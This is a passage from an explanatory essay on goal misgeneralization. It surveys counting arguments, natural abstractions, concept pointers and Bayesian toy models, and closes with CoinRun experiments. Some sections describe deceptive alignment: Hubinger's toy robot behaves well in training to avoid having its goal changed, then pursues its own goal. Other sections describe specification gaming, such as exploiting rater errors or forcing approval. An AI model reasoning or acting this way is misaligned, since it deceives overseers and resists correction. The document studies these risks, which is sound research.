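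Carlsmith also asks what about training keeps networks from overfitting, and whether it rules out schemers. If training favours models that behave similarly on training and test data, this may not rule out schemers, since a schemer pursues the same goal in both. If training favours simplicity, some wrong goals may be simpler than the right one. He would also want to know what any such explanation predicts about goal misgeneralization without scheming.

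Overfitting and goal misgeneralization are different failures. An overfitted network fails on new examples of the same kind as its training data, whereas the coin agent does very well on new levels of the same kind. Networks rarely overfit, but we would expect that whether they learn the intended goal or a proxy. Belrose and Pope cite research showing that training performance predicts performance well even on test data that look fairly different. That is some evidence of a helpful bias, but the coin agent shows that the bias doesn't always select the intended goal.

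Belrose and Pope also object that goals are only a way of describing patterns in behaviour, so it makes no sense to count them as separate items. They compare the worry about proxies to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. In their view, evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. This is a good reason to distrust a count of internal goals, but goal misgeneralization doesn't depend on such a count. Whether a frog surrounded by drifting black pellets snaps at them would matter to the frog, however we describe its goal.

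### What to count, and how to weight it

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the same discussion that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs instead of behaviours. He treats each program as an endless string of random bits. If a program for addition takes n bits and ignores the rest, a fraction 2^−n of all strings will implement it. A program that memorizes answers has to contain them, which takes many more bits, so a much smaller fraction of strings will implement it. By this count, programs that generalize are far more common than programs that memorize.

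Hubinger argued that such a count could still favor schemers, because giving a model *some* long-term goal might take fewer bits than giving it the intended one, and the bits that determine which long-term goal it has could then take any value. Ordinary proxies lack this advantage because pursuing them has to earn high reward directly, which restricts what they can be. Even a successful counting argument for scheming would therefore be little evidence of how often an agent learns a proxy like "go to the end of the level".

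Belrose answered that Hubinger's method gives exponentially more weight to shorter programs, so it isn't indifferent, and that there is little reason to think neural networks work this way. The first point shows that each side can get the answer it expects by choosing what to count. That choice amounts to a prior, an assumption about which outcomes training reaches most easily.

Researchers can study this prior in real networks. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate how much of the space of possible weights produces behaviour close to that of a given network. For a small language model with 31 million parameters, randomly chosen weights have about a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in such a region. Overfitted networks occupied smaller regions than comparable networks that generalized well. This fits the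 "volume hypothesis" that training tends to find solutions that occupy more of the space.

The training algorithm may also have its own bias. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared ordinary training with picking weights at random until the network fits the data. Ordinary training generalized better, but its advantage generally shrank as the dataset grew. Neither study measured goals. If their results do apply to goals, the training algorithm's bias might be especially important because so few episodes distinguish the intended goal from its proxies.

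Even if volume decided which goal an agent learns, it wouldn't necessarily favour the intended one. According to a conjecture in the forum post about apples and shields, simpler goals occupy more of the space because they constrain fewer parameters. On that view, the coin agent may have learned to go to the end of the level because that is simpler than also looking for a coin. One commenter suggested that the order in which an agent learns things might matter more.

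The role of the prior is easy to express. Let F be the set of goals that fit every reward equally well, g\* the intended goal and P(g) the prior probability of goal g. If training arrives at goals in proportion to this prior, the probability that the agent learns the intended goal is

$$P(g^*\mid\text{training})=\frac{P(g^*)}{\sum_{g\in F}P(g)}.$$

If the intended goal has 999 rivals and all are equally likely, its probability is 0.1%. If it is 10,000 times as likely as each rival, its probability is about 91%. Even with a million rivals, its probability is about 99% if their combined prior probability is only a hundredth of its own. The risk therefore can't be estimated from the number of rivals without some claim about how likely each one is. The part of the counting argument that still holds is Carlsmith's more modest point that when nobody knows the prior, the existence of many rivals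 is a reason to take the possibility of a wrong goal seriously.

Pretraining changes both parts of this calculation. It can raise the prior probability of the intended goal, particularly if a goal can easily point to a concept the model already has. It may even make the intended goal possible, since an agent that can't tell the coin from the end of the level can't specifically want the coin. But pretraining also adds rivals to F, including some that reward can never count against. A model that learns what honesty is from human writing also learns what people mistake for honesty. As Ngo and colleagues point out, a model that understands its developers' goals need not adopt them. The hopeful view therefore holds only if pretraining favours the intended concept over the closely related ones it also teaches.

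## The argument that a thin goal can rest on concepts learned in pretraining

In the pointer argument, reward only has to make a concept the model learned in pretraining guide what it does. People disagree about whether it will be the right concept.

### Internalizing an objective or pointing at it

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) drew the distinction behind this argument. It considered trained networks that search for actions serving some objective of their own, and described two ways the objective that developers reward could get into such a network. One is *internalization*, in which training adjusts the network's own objective until it matches the rewarded one. The other is *modelling*, in which the network learns what the rewarded objective is in much the same way it learns other facts about the world.

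A network might model the rewarded objective without pursuing it. Training could then change the network's own objective so that it "points to" the model, which Hubinger and colleagues call corrigible alignment. A pointer can be much shorter than an internalized objective, which has to contain every detail from the start. With a pointer, the agent can work out the details from what it observes.

Human evolution illustrates how hard it is to instill a goal when the learner lacks the concept it refers to. Early humans couldn't have learned from their senses that DNA existed, so evolution could have made them care about spreading their genes only if they were born with a model of DNA. Caring about food and pain required much less inborn knowledge, because these relate directly to what people sense. A game-playing agent trained from scratch is in a similar position to early humans, whereas a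 language model already has many concepts that a goal could refer to.

### Natural abstractions

Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, gives a detailed version of the pointer argument. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they did, including whatever their values led them to do, but the values would be hard to find among the molecules. To use the values as a target, someone would have to specify which features of the simulation correspond to them, a correspondence Wentworth calls an embedding. The same is true of the trees in a simulated forest, so accurate prediction alone doesn't make a concept easy to point at.

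Neural networks trained for prediction often have a simple embedding of "tree", such as one neuron or one direction in the activity of a few neurons. Wentworth argues that this is because "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a summary of everything about one part of the world that matters for predicting things far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a tree makes no predictable difference to a distant observer, because the random motion of the air swamps any effect it has. A network can't represent every molecule, so it benefits from learning the summary. Networks with different designs and training data should learn similar summaries.

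Wentworth thinks that "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that it includes information about people's values, just as "tree" includes information about branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values.

Wentworth later clarified that he was confident only about the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. Values themselves vary more between cultures than ideas of what counts as a tree. He added in another comment that the 70% had been for this narrower claim together with the general hypothesis about natural abstractions, and that he would now say at least 85%. The higher figure supports the pointer argument less than the original one seemed to, because a system could have excellent concepts of everything people care about without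 a simple concept of what they want done about it. Wentworth's fallback is that values only need to be simple to describe once the system has learned many other abstractions. This weaker condition amounts to saying that the goal is thin.

Language models might not need natural abstractions to learn human concepts. One reviewer of Wentworth's post pointed out that any system trained on text will learn what people mean by "human values", because people use the phrase. But the reviewer considered this everyday concept a contradictory mess and wouldn't want a powerful AI to maximize it. The values that an ideal philosopher would endorse after long reflection might be a better target, but the reviewer doubted that anyone could recognize them from ten examples. This problem is less severe for modest goals. People mostly agree on what "do what the user asked" means, though it is unclear in some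 cases.

Some researchers doubt that AI systems will share human concepts at all. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that this is his main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk. On Wentworth's reading, Yudkowsky expects AI systems to use concepts fundamentally alien to ours, at least where it matters. Yudkowsky replied that more of the disagreement probably came from his doubt that machine learning can reliably aim an AI in any direction its builders choose, even if a fairly short description of that direction exists.

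### How many bits a pointer takes

If a goal is a pointer to a concept the model has already learned, a complicated goal might take hardly more information to specify than a simple one. Carlsmith gives a rough estimate in *Simplicity arguments*, a section of *Scheming AIs*. Suppose a model has 2^50 concepts, or about 10^15, that could become goals. Each concept could be given a different 50-bit label, so an efficient set of labels needs at most 50 bits on average. If each bit takes up one parameter, an average pointer needs at most 50 parameters, which is one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters.

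The concept itself takes up much more space. Carlsmith estimates that a trillion-parameter model uses at most about a million parameters to represent honesty, assuming that it has at least 10,000 concepts of similar complexity and uses no more than 1% of its capacity for them. But the model needs this concept to understand the world whether or not honesty is its goal. He compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be the more complicated concept, but it isn't clear why someone who understood both would need more information to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure.

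This argument weakens the claim that training favours wrong goals because they are simpler. Hubinger and colleagues expected that several wrong objectives would usually be simpler than any right one, because there are many more wrong ones. The difference in simplicity could be large if a network had to store its whole objective separately from its world model, but it may be a few dozen bits if the network only has to store a pointer into that model.

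Whether a few dozen bits matter depends on how training favours simplicity. Carlsmith finds it most plausible that simpler algorithms leave more parameters free to do something else that earns reward. On this account, saving 50 parameters out of a trillion would make almost no difference. But suppose training arrived at goals with probability proportional to 2^−k, where k is the length of the pointer in bits. The ratio between the prior probabilities of a wrong goal g and the intended goal g\* would then be

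$$\frac{P(g)}{P(g^*)}=2^{\,k(g^*)-k(g)}.$$

If each extra bit in a goal's pointer halved the goal's initial likelihood, a wrong goal with a 10-bit pointer would start out about a trillion times as likely as the intended goal with a 50-bit pointer. Nobody has shown that training weights goals this way, but the 50-bit estimate doesn't rule it out.

Only a few concepts can have such short pointers. If no label is the beginning of another, so that the model can tell where each one ends, the lengths of the labels have to satisfy

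$$\sum_i 2^{-k_i}\le 1.$$

At most 1,024 concepts can therefore have labels of ten bits or fewer, so it matters which concepts these are. Carlsmith suggests that training may make a concept easier to turn into a goal if it is prominent in the training tasks. Otherwise, an agent trained to collect gold coins might want to maximize hydrogen just because hydrogen was the simplest thing to want, which he finds implausible.

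Prominence in training would favor the intended goal, but it would also favor reward and approval, which are involved in every episode. The estimate therefore gives some reason to worry less about strange, simple goals unrelated to training, but much less reason to expect training to produce the intended goal rather than an equally prominent proxy. Carlsmith doubts that we should rely on the picture of a separate goal pointing into a database of concepts, and he thinks it is very uncertain how much it takes to turn a concept into a goal.

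### The window between too little data and too much

Wentworth next assumes that any data developers use to teach the goal will be an imperfect proxy for what people want. With enough of this data, a system could learn to predict the rating process, including its errors, and score better than it would by doing what people want.

Suppose instead that the data developers use as a proxy for people's real values are so noisy that they fit those values about as well as they fit the rating process. Suppose also that the system starts from a pretrained network with a simple embedding of those values. Using that embedding to predict the ratings would be an easy way to score well, so training might settle on it before the system learns enough about the raters to do better.

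The reviewer who discussed everyday human values gives the analogy of someone who doesn't speak your language pointing to two power outlets. You would assume they meant power outlets, although "places one shouldn't touch with a screwdriver" fits both examples equally well. Two examples are enough because the concept of a power outlet comes to mind much more readily.

This works only if the data are good enough to single out the intended concept but too poor to reveal how the rating process differs from it. Suppose raters reward honest answers but tend to miss errors in long ones. After a hundred ratings, honesty may explain the scores well, and the raters' mistakes may look like noise. After a million, the pattern in those mistakes may be clear, and a model could score higher by writing long answers with hidden errors.

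Wentworth warns that the window may not exist. He expects most of developers' objectives to be so bad that even a little data would distinguish them from what people want. Developers might still find one that works by trying many and keeping the systems that seem to behave well. But this selection would also favour systems that only appear to work, which is the main failure he expects.

He gives this step a 10–20% chance of success if the network has a simple embedding of human values. Multiplying by his 70% gives 7–14%, in line with his overall figure of about 10%. He puts the chance of long-term success at perhaps half that. These figures are personal judgments, and the reviewer with the power-outlet analogy thought 10% much too high. They also concern human values as a whole, so they are of little use for estimating the chances of instilling a more modest goal.

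This is the only part of the pointer argument where it helps if reward provides little information. A system that learns less from its reward may also learn fewer of the reward's errors, which protects against specification failure. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct and there are no errors to learn, so having fewer episodes that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy has no such advantage.

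Pretraining can affect both edges of the window. A second reviewer pointed out that if a goal is simple to describe using what a system has learned from plentiful observations, the system should need fewer labelled examples to learn it, which would move the lower edge down. The reviewer added that the number of examples can't fall to zero, and that some assumption still has to connect the labels to what people value. But pretraining also teaches a model about raters and their mistakes, so the model could learn the rating process from less data, which would lower the upper edge too.

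### The rating process and Byrnes's trade-off

A commenter on the post argued that a system good at predicting people would have concepts of what various groups *say* about values, as well as any concept of the values themselves. If the training data came from what people say, one of the concepts of what they say would probably fit the data better than a concept of the values. The system wouldn't need to work out the rating process from scratch, since it could use a concept of that process it already had.

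A pointer to "whatever the rater approves of" doesn't need to contain the rater's particular errors, because the system could fill them in as it learned about the rater. Hubinger and colleagues see the same advantage in pointing at the right objective. This answers the possible reply that a pretrained model doesn't know these errors and so needs extra data to model them.

Steven Byrnes, who studies hypothetical AI systems with a brain-like design, questions whether the intended concept is the simpler one. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading", both of which require a model of what the other person believes. Byrnes expects a system to learn the second one first, because getting caught immediately annoys the other person. If so, adding noise or stopping training early wouldn't help, since the system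 would be learning the wrong goal from its first update.

Byrnes describes a more general trade-off. The systems he has in mind have one learning process for knowledge and another for desires. Being told that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes what you know without changing what you want, whereas enjoying a new activity gives you a desire to repeat it. The second process uses reward to update desires, and developers have to decide how far to let it run:

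- If it runs for too long, the AI's desires come to match the reward function too closely, including its errors. An AI rewarded for positive human feedback might learn to force people to provide it. This is specification gaming, the exploitation of flaws in a reward.
- If it stops too soon, the desires may be wrong in ways that further updates would have corrected. Byrnes identifies this with goal misgeneralization. Which desires the AI ends up with may also depend on accidents such as the order in which it acquired them.

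Stopping at the right moment would solve the problem only if the AI had the intended desire at some point. Byrnes therefore considers blocking some updates while allowing others. He thinks human compassion may work like this. People learn it mainly when others are present, and harming someone who is absent doesn't gradually teach them to stop caring, even if they gain from it. Developers might also find a concept such as "human flourishing" in an AI's world model, make it a strong desire directly, and limit later changes. Byrnes has become more pessimistic about this and proposes no solution to the trade-off.

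The trade-off applies less neatly to language models. Reward and prediction usually train the same weights, so developers can't simply stop one process and continue the other. More updates also won't necessarily correct a wrong goal, since reward doesn't favor the intended goal over a proxy that always earns as much.

### Knowing a goal without pursuing it

A model can understand what its developers want and use this knowledge only to predict their behavior. Wentworth argued in the discussion under his post that if the intended goal is a natural abstraction, a trained system is much less likely to pursue a rough approximation of it.

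Evan Hubinger replied that Wentworth's argument counts against ordinary proxies but not against deceptive alignment, in which an agent with a different goal behaves well to avoid being changed. Such an agent has learned the intended concept correctly, as part of its world model. Hubinger thought the argument was even a reason to think deception more likely. If the concept first appears in the world model, training still has to get the agent to act on it, and arguably one of the simplest ways is for the agent to pursue the concept as a means to some other end.

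Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper gives a toy example of why an agent would pursue the rewarded goal during training while wanting something else. Developers reward a robot for reaching corner A of a small grid, but it wants to reach corner B as often as possible. There are five episodes, and training can change the robot only after each of the first two. If it goes to B in the first episode, training changes its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the remaining three. Going to B in those episodes is goal misgeneralization, even though the robot knew all along what the developers wanted.

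To be deceptive, the robot must care about what happens after the next update, know that training is selecting for some objective and roughly what that objective is, and expect that the threat of being changed will end. Once it behaves perfectly to avoid being changed, reward puts little further pressure on its goal. Hubinger and colleagues therefore worried that an agent might become deceptive before training could connect its goal to the right concept. They also noted that looking for chances to defect takes computation that an honest agent could spend on the task. On complex tasks, this disadvantage might be small.

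The order of events is more favourable for language models than for the robot, which has a goal of its own before it learns what its developers reward. A language model learns about people's aims in pretraining, before it receives any reward for pursuing one, so reward could tie the model's goal to the intended concept before it develops a competing long-term goal. This would remove the motive for deception. But if Marks and colleagues are right that pretraining produces a repertoire of characters, some of those characters may already have long-term aims. How much the order helps therefore depends on which character early post-training brings out.

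### Concepts under strong optimization

Reward could also select the right concept and still produce a bad result, because a concept that is good enough for prediction may fail when an agent optimizes for it. Another commenter on Wentworth's post predicted that networks trained on different data would often disagree about whether edge cases such as logs, saplings and plastic Christmas trees count as trees. These disagreements have little effect on most predictions, but an agent trying to produce as many "trees" as possible might make whichever edge case was easiest.

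Byrnes describes a related problem that he calls *concept extrapolation*. A concept is a bundle of associations that usually go together, but new situations can separate them. For example, helping an unhappy religious fundamentalist leave their faith fits some ideas of human flourishing and conflicts with others. People consult their own moral reactions when they consider such cases. An AI without similar reactions could rely only on the associations. Byrnes thinks people overlook this difference and therefore overestimate how well an AI's concept will extend to new cases.

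A commenter on Byrnes's essay replied that models like Claude Opus already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar situations, using moral intuitions they got from pretraining text and later training. Byrnes had anticipated an objection like this, arguing that strange scenarios aren't really new to language models because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. That makes good answers about imagined futures weaker evidence that models can handle unfamiliar situations, but it also means pretraining covers many situations that developers could never include in reward training.

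Byrnes's *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) argues that some concepts may break down as an AI learns more. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and they press it, we say that Bob manipulated them, because we trace the action back to his free will and not to theirs. Byrnes thinks this relies on a mistaken idea of free will as something with no earlier causes. An AI that could predict people in detail would see causes behind all their choices, including those they made after honest advice. The difference between advising and manipulating might then mean little to it, even if "don't manipulate people" had been a simple and useful concept earlier. Byrnes reviews several proposals for defining the difference more rigorously and finds none that solves this problem.

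A pointer might still work after such a change if it referred, for example, to what people *mean* by manipulation. The agent could then keep using their judgments even after it stopped finding the concept useful for its own predictions. But Byrnes worries that an AI with other strong aims could gradually change those judgments, on which its goal would depend. The AI's behaviour during training might give no sign of the problem.

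## A worked model of when few bits select the intended goal

The underdetermination argument depends on how many goals fit the rewards, and the pointer argument depends on how easily training reaches the intended goal. A small Bayesian model combines these two factors. Its numbers are invented for illustration, so the useful result is how its answers change with the assumptions.

Let g\* be the intended goal and D the record of training. Then

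$$P(g^*\mid D)=\frac{P(g^*)\,P(D\mid g^*)}{\sum_g P(g)\,P(D\mid g)}.$$

P(g) is the prior probability of goal g, as before. P(D | g) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed rewards if the developers had been rewarding g. The model assumes that training produces each goal with the probability calculated from this formula. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same formula to model how a learner infers a rule from a few example numbers.

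### A million equally likely goals

Suppose an agent could adopt any of 2^20 goals, about a million, and all are equally likely beforehand. The intended goal predicts every reward correctly. Each wrong goal has a 1/2 chance of surviving a proxy-distinguishing episode, since an episode that exposes one proxy may not expose another. After n of these episodes,

$$P(g^*\mid D)=\frac{1}{1+(2^{20}-1)\,2^{-n}}.$$

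It takes 20 bits to pick one goal out of a million, and each episode supplies one bit. The probability of the intended goal is therefore about 0.1% after 10 episodes, 50% after 20 and 99.9% after 30. These probabilities are based on the average number of wrong goals that survive. After 20 episodes that average is one, but there is about a 37% chance that none has survived.

Wrong goals that resemble the intended one take longer to eliminate. If each had a 90% chance of surviving an episode that distinguishes proxies from the intended goal, it would take about 132 such episodes for the intended goal to reach 50% and 198 to reach 99.9%.

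### A head start from pretraining

Now suppose pretraining has made the intended goal much easier to reach, with a prior of 1/32, while the other goals share the remaining 31/32. If wrong goals again have a 1/2 chance of surviving each episode, the probability of the intended goal is

$$P(g^*\mid D)=\frac{1}{1+31\cdot 2^{-n}}.$$

This is about 51% after 5 episodes and 97% after 10. With equal priors, 10 episodes left it at 0.1%.

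A goal with a higher prior takes fewer bits to specify. As *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) explains, an efficient code gives shorter labels to more likely hypotheses. A prior of 1/32 corresponds to 5 bits and a prior of one in 2^20 to 20 bits, so at one bit per episode, the higher prior saves 15 episodes.

The number of wrong goals makes no difference once their combined prior is fixed. Wilson (2025) makes a similar point about neural networks in general in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. He argues that a model that can represent a huge range of solutions can still generalize well if it has a "soft" preference for some over others. One of his examples is a 15th-order polynomial, which is flexible enough to fit very complicated data. With a penalty that increased with the order of each term, it did as well as or better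 than the alternatives he tested on both simple and complicated data.

The result also doesn't depend on how the wrong goals' share of the prior is split among them, as long as they all survive equally often. It would be the same even if one of them had a prior of 1/2. It changes if a wrong goal with a high prior is also more likely to survive than the others.

### A proxy that reward never counts against

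Keep the intended goal's prior at 1/32 and add a proxy with a prior of 1/8 that earns the same reward as the intended goal in every training episode. The remaining goals have a combined prior of 27/32 and still have a 1/2 chance of surviving each episode that distinguishes them from the intended goal. Then

$$P(g^*\mid D)=\frac{1}{5+27\cdot 2^{-n}}.$$

The probability of the intended goal is about 17% after 5 episodes and 19.9% after 10, and it never exceeds 20%, however many episodes follow. Reward rules out the other goals but leaves the intended goal and one rival in their original ratio of 1 to 4. If their priors were swapped, the limit would be 80%.

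Episodes that distinguish this proxy from the intended goal would remove the limit. Once the other goals are gone, if the proxy has a 1/2 chance of surviving each such episode, two episodes would make it and the intended goal equally likely, and ten would raise the intended goal's probability to 99.6%. The method in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* doesn't require developers to know beforehand what the proxy is or which levels expose it, but they must be able to find those levels and train on them. If no level available before deployment exposes the proxy, the method needs other assumptions. In this model, the developers would have to change the prior.

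A learner might also get evidence about the intended goal from which episodes the developers chose. For example, 2 and 8 are both even numbers and powers of two, but there are 50 even numbers up to 100 and only six powers of two from 2 to 64. If someone picks two examples at random from the numbers that fit the rule, they are about 69 times as likely to pick this pair if the rule is "powers of two" as they are if it is "even numbers". *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* includes this effect in its model. Similarly, a coin in every level could be evidence that the developers wanted the agent to do more than reach the end.

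This inference can't come from policy-gradient updates, which depend only on the rewards. A pretrained model might make it by reasoning about its own training, though it wouldn't necessarily pursue the goal it inferred.

### A rater who makes mistakes

So far the rewards have been correct. Now suppose that the developers want honest answers and that a rater labels each answer as honest or dishonest, getting one label in eight wrong. If honesty is the goal behind the labels, each correct label had a probability of 7/8 and each mistaken one a probability of 1/8. "Please the rater" starts out 32 times less likely than honesty, but it predicts every label, including the mistakes. After c correct labels and e mistaken ones, the odds of honesty against pleasing the rater are

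$$\frac{P(\text{honesty}\mid D)}{P(\text{please the rater}\mid D)}=32\left(\frac{7}{8}\right)^{c}\left(\frac{1}{8}\right)^{e}.$$

The odds in favor of honesty fall from 32 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1 after 8 labels with one mistake, and to about 0.08 to 1 (13 to 1 against) after 16 labels with two mistakes. Each label lowers the odds of honesty by about 0.54 bits on average, so the initial five-bit advantage lasts for about nine labels. An initial advantage of a million to one would last for only about 37. If the rater were wrong 1% of the time, a five-bit advantage would last for about 62 labels.

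Some labels are still useful for ruling out other goals. Suppose honesty has a prior probability of 1/32, pleasing the rater has 1/1,024, and the rest belongs to goals with an even chance of predicting each label. Suppose also that the rater gets one label wrong in each group of eight, so that honesty predicts each label with probability 7/8, while pleasing the rater predicts every label. The probability of honesty rises from 3% to 24% after the first 8 labels, because they count heavily against the other goals, then falls to 7% after 16, because the rater's errors favor pleasing the rater. This is a small example of the window described in *Alignment By Default*.

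More data hurts here, but the result is specification failure because the labels are wrong. If the rater had made no mistakes in training, both goals would have predicted every label and the odds would have stayed at 32 to 1. Any later harm from pleasing the rater would then have been goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that a system can have both problems.

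An error rate of one in eight isn't extreme. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) lists four agreement rates from earlier studies of human feedback, ranging from 63% to 77%, between annotators or between annotators and researchers. Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences in preference, though. The calculation assumes that the mistakes are predictable. If they were random, a concept of the rater wouldn't help predict them, so more labels wouldn't favour the goal of pleasing the rater.

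Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, stress that human errors are often systematic. They consider an AI that tries to infer what a person wants from their behaviour. The AI has to split the behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into actions and contains all the person's biases. Any reward function fits the behaviour if paired with a suitable planner.

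A preference for simple explanations doesn't solve this. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that one of the simplest explanations is that people always want exactly what they do, which treats every mistake as intentional. Another explanation, about as simple as the sensible one, is that people want the opposite of what we think they want and are systematically bad at getting it. Choosing among these explanations requires assumptions about human error that we can't get from observation alone.

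This makes it harder to argue that honesty has a head start because it is simpler than the rater's opinion. A language model may have a better basis for telling the two apart, because people constantly write about one another's mistakes and, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, often agree about them. But the model would still have to treat those judgments as correct, rather than just as more behaviour to predict.

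### The Occam bound

Another piece of mathematics seems to support the pointer argument without assuming anything about how training chooses between goals. Suppose that at most 2^L goals have descriptions of L bits, and that the agent's goal is one of them. It agrees with the intended goal about what to do in all m training situations, each an independent random draw from the same source. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new situations from that source in which the two goals disagree is at most

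$$\frac{L\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

For a 50-bit goal, 10,000 situations and δ = 0.01, this is 0.39%. Doubling the goal's length to 100 bits raises it only to 0.74%.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, gives a short proof of the bound in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). If a goal disagrees with the intended one in more than a fraction ε of situations, the chance that it agrees in all m training situations is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most 2^L such goals, so the chance that any of them agrees in all m training situations is at most 2^L e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

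Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by giving each candidate one trial shot. If there are too many poor archers, one of them will probably shoot well by luck. Limiting the length of goals is like having fewer archers, and adding training situations is like giving each archer more shots.

Wilson gives a version that allows for mistakes in training and uses a prior instead of a fixed length. With the same m and δ, a goal with a prior of 2^−50 would have an error rate at most 4.4 percentage points above its training error. The guarantee holds even if the prior doesn't describe what training favours, though a poorly chosen prior makes it weaker.

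The statistician Cosma Shalizi objects in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* that the result doesn't depend on the rules being simple. The bound would hold for any list of 2^50 goals drawn up in advance, however convoluted. Short descriptions help because there are few of them, which gives no reason to think that the intended goal has a short description.

Like Zhu and colleagues' bound for small updates, the guarantee covers only situations similar to those in training. Aaronson considers this the theorem's most serious drawback. He says the theorem applies to a student who prepares for an exam by solving last year's problems, but not to a scientist predicting something unlike anything observed before.

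A proxy that disagrees with the intended goal in one situation in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of never disagreeing with it in 10,000 training situations. This is consistent with the bound, because the proxy would rarely cause trouble if the mix of situations stayed the same. If no kind of situation became more than ten times as common after training, the 0.39% limit would rise to at most 3.9%. But no such limit applies to situations that never occurred in training, however short the goal is.

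The bound doesn't protect against a mistaken rater either. If the agent has learned to please the rater, the bound guarantees only that it will usually keep doing so in similar situations.

### How real training differs from the model

Real training doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, though one common method comes close to it in a limited sense. Developers often reward a language model while penalizing it for moving too far from the pretrained model π₀. Korbak and colleagues write the objective as

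$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_0),$$

where r(x) is the reward for output x, D_KL measures how far the new model π has moved, and β sets the size of the penalty. The model that maximizes this objective is

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for an agent's whole trajectory. The objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence between π and π\*, so it is highest when the two are the same.

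Two outputs with equal reward therefore keep the probability ratio they had in the pretrained model, just as the intended goal and its undetected proxy did. But this result applies to outputs, not goals. Evidence also doesn't accumulate here, because β fixes the strength of the update and more episodes only bring the model closer to the same π\*. The objective covers only the training prompts, so it doesn't determine what the model will do on other prompts. In practice the penalty may matter less than the formula suggests, because explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping training early, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023).

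Some evidence suggests that ordinary training behaves roughly like Bayesian updating. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compared how often standard networks learned particular functions with the probabilities Bayes' rule would assign them. The two correlated well, and the paper describes the training algorithm as "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser". *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that a version of the algorithm can approximate Bayesian inference if its settings are chosen to do so. Neither result is about goals. Training could also roughly match Bayes' rule and still be off by a factor of four, which was the only difference between the intended goal and its proxy.

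The model also assumes that an agent has a single goal. In the number game, the Bayesian learner averages the predictions of all the rules, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that combined goals in this way might pursue the intended goal and the proxy at the same time. A result of 20% would then describe how much influence the intended goal has, not how often training produces an agent that pursues it. An agent might also pursue different goals in different contexts, which a single probability can't describe.

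The largest gap is that nobody knows the priors. Description length can't settle them, because it depends on which concepts a system treats as basic. Aaronson discusses Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which means green before a certain date and blue afterwards. "All emeralds are green" is simpler than "all emeralds are grue" in English, but the reverse is true in a language that has "grue" and lacks "green". Aaronson argues that such differences in vocabulary matter less as learning problems get larger, because they usually add only a limited amount to each description's length. For a thin goal, that amount could decide the outcome, because five extra bits change the odds by a factor of 32.

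Researchers can learn something about these priors by training agents on rewards that fit several goals, then testing them in situations where those goals lead to different behavior. This is easiest with small agents trained from scratch, because the researchers control every episode.

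## Evidence from small agents trained by reinforcement learning

Most direct evidence about goal misgeneralization comes from agents that play simple games.

### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues adapted three games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically so that agents can't succeed by memorizing them. They typically trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

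In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the right-hand end. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere the agent could reach, and the agent generally ran past it.

An agent that ignores coins will still hit some of them by accident. To allow for this, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and compared the agent with a simple rule that moved or jumped to the right at random. Over 50,000 test levels, the agent got the coin 59.13% of the time and the random rule got it 55.50% of the time. The small difference may only reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Shah and colleagues found the same failure with a different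 training algorithm and a network with memory. Their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible. Langosco and colleagues used another baseline and found that their agent missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have had some effect.

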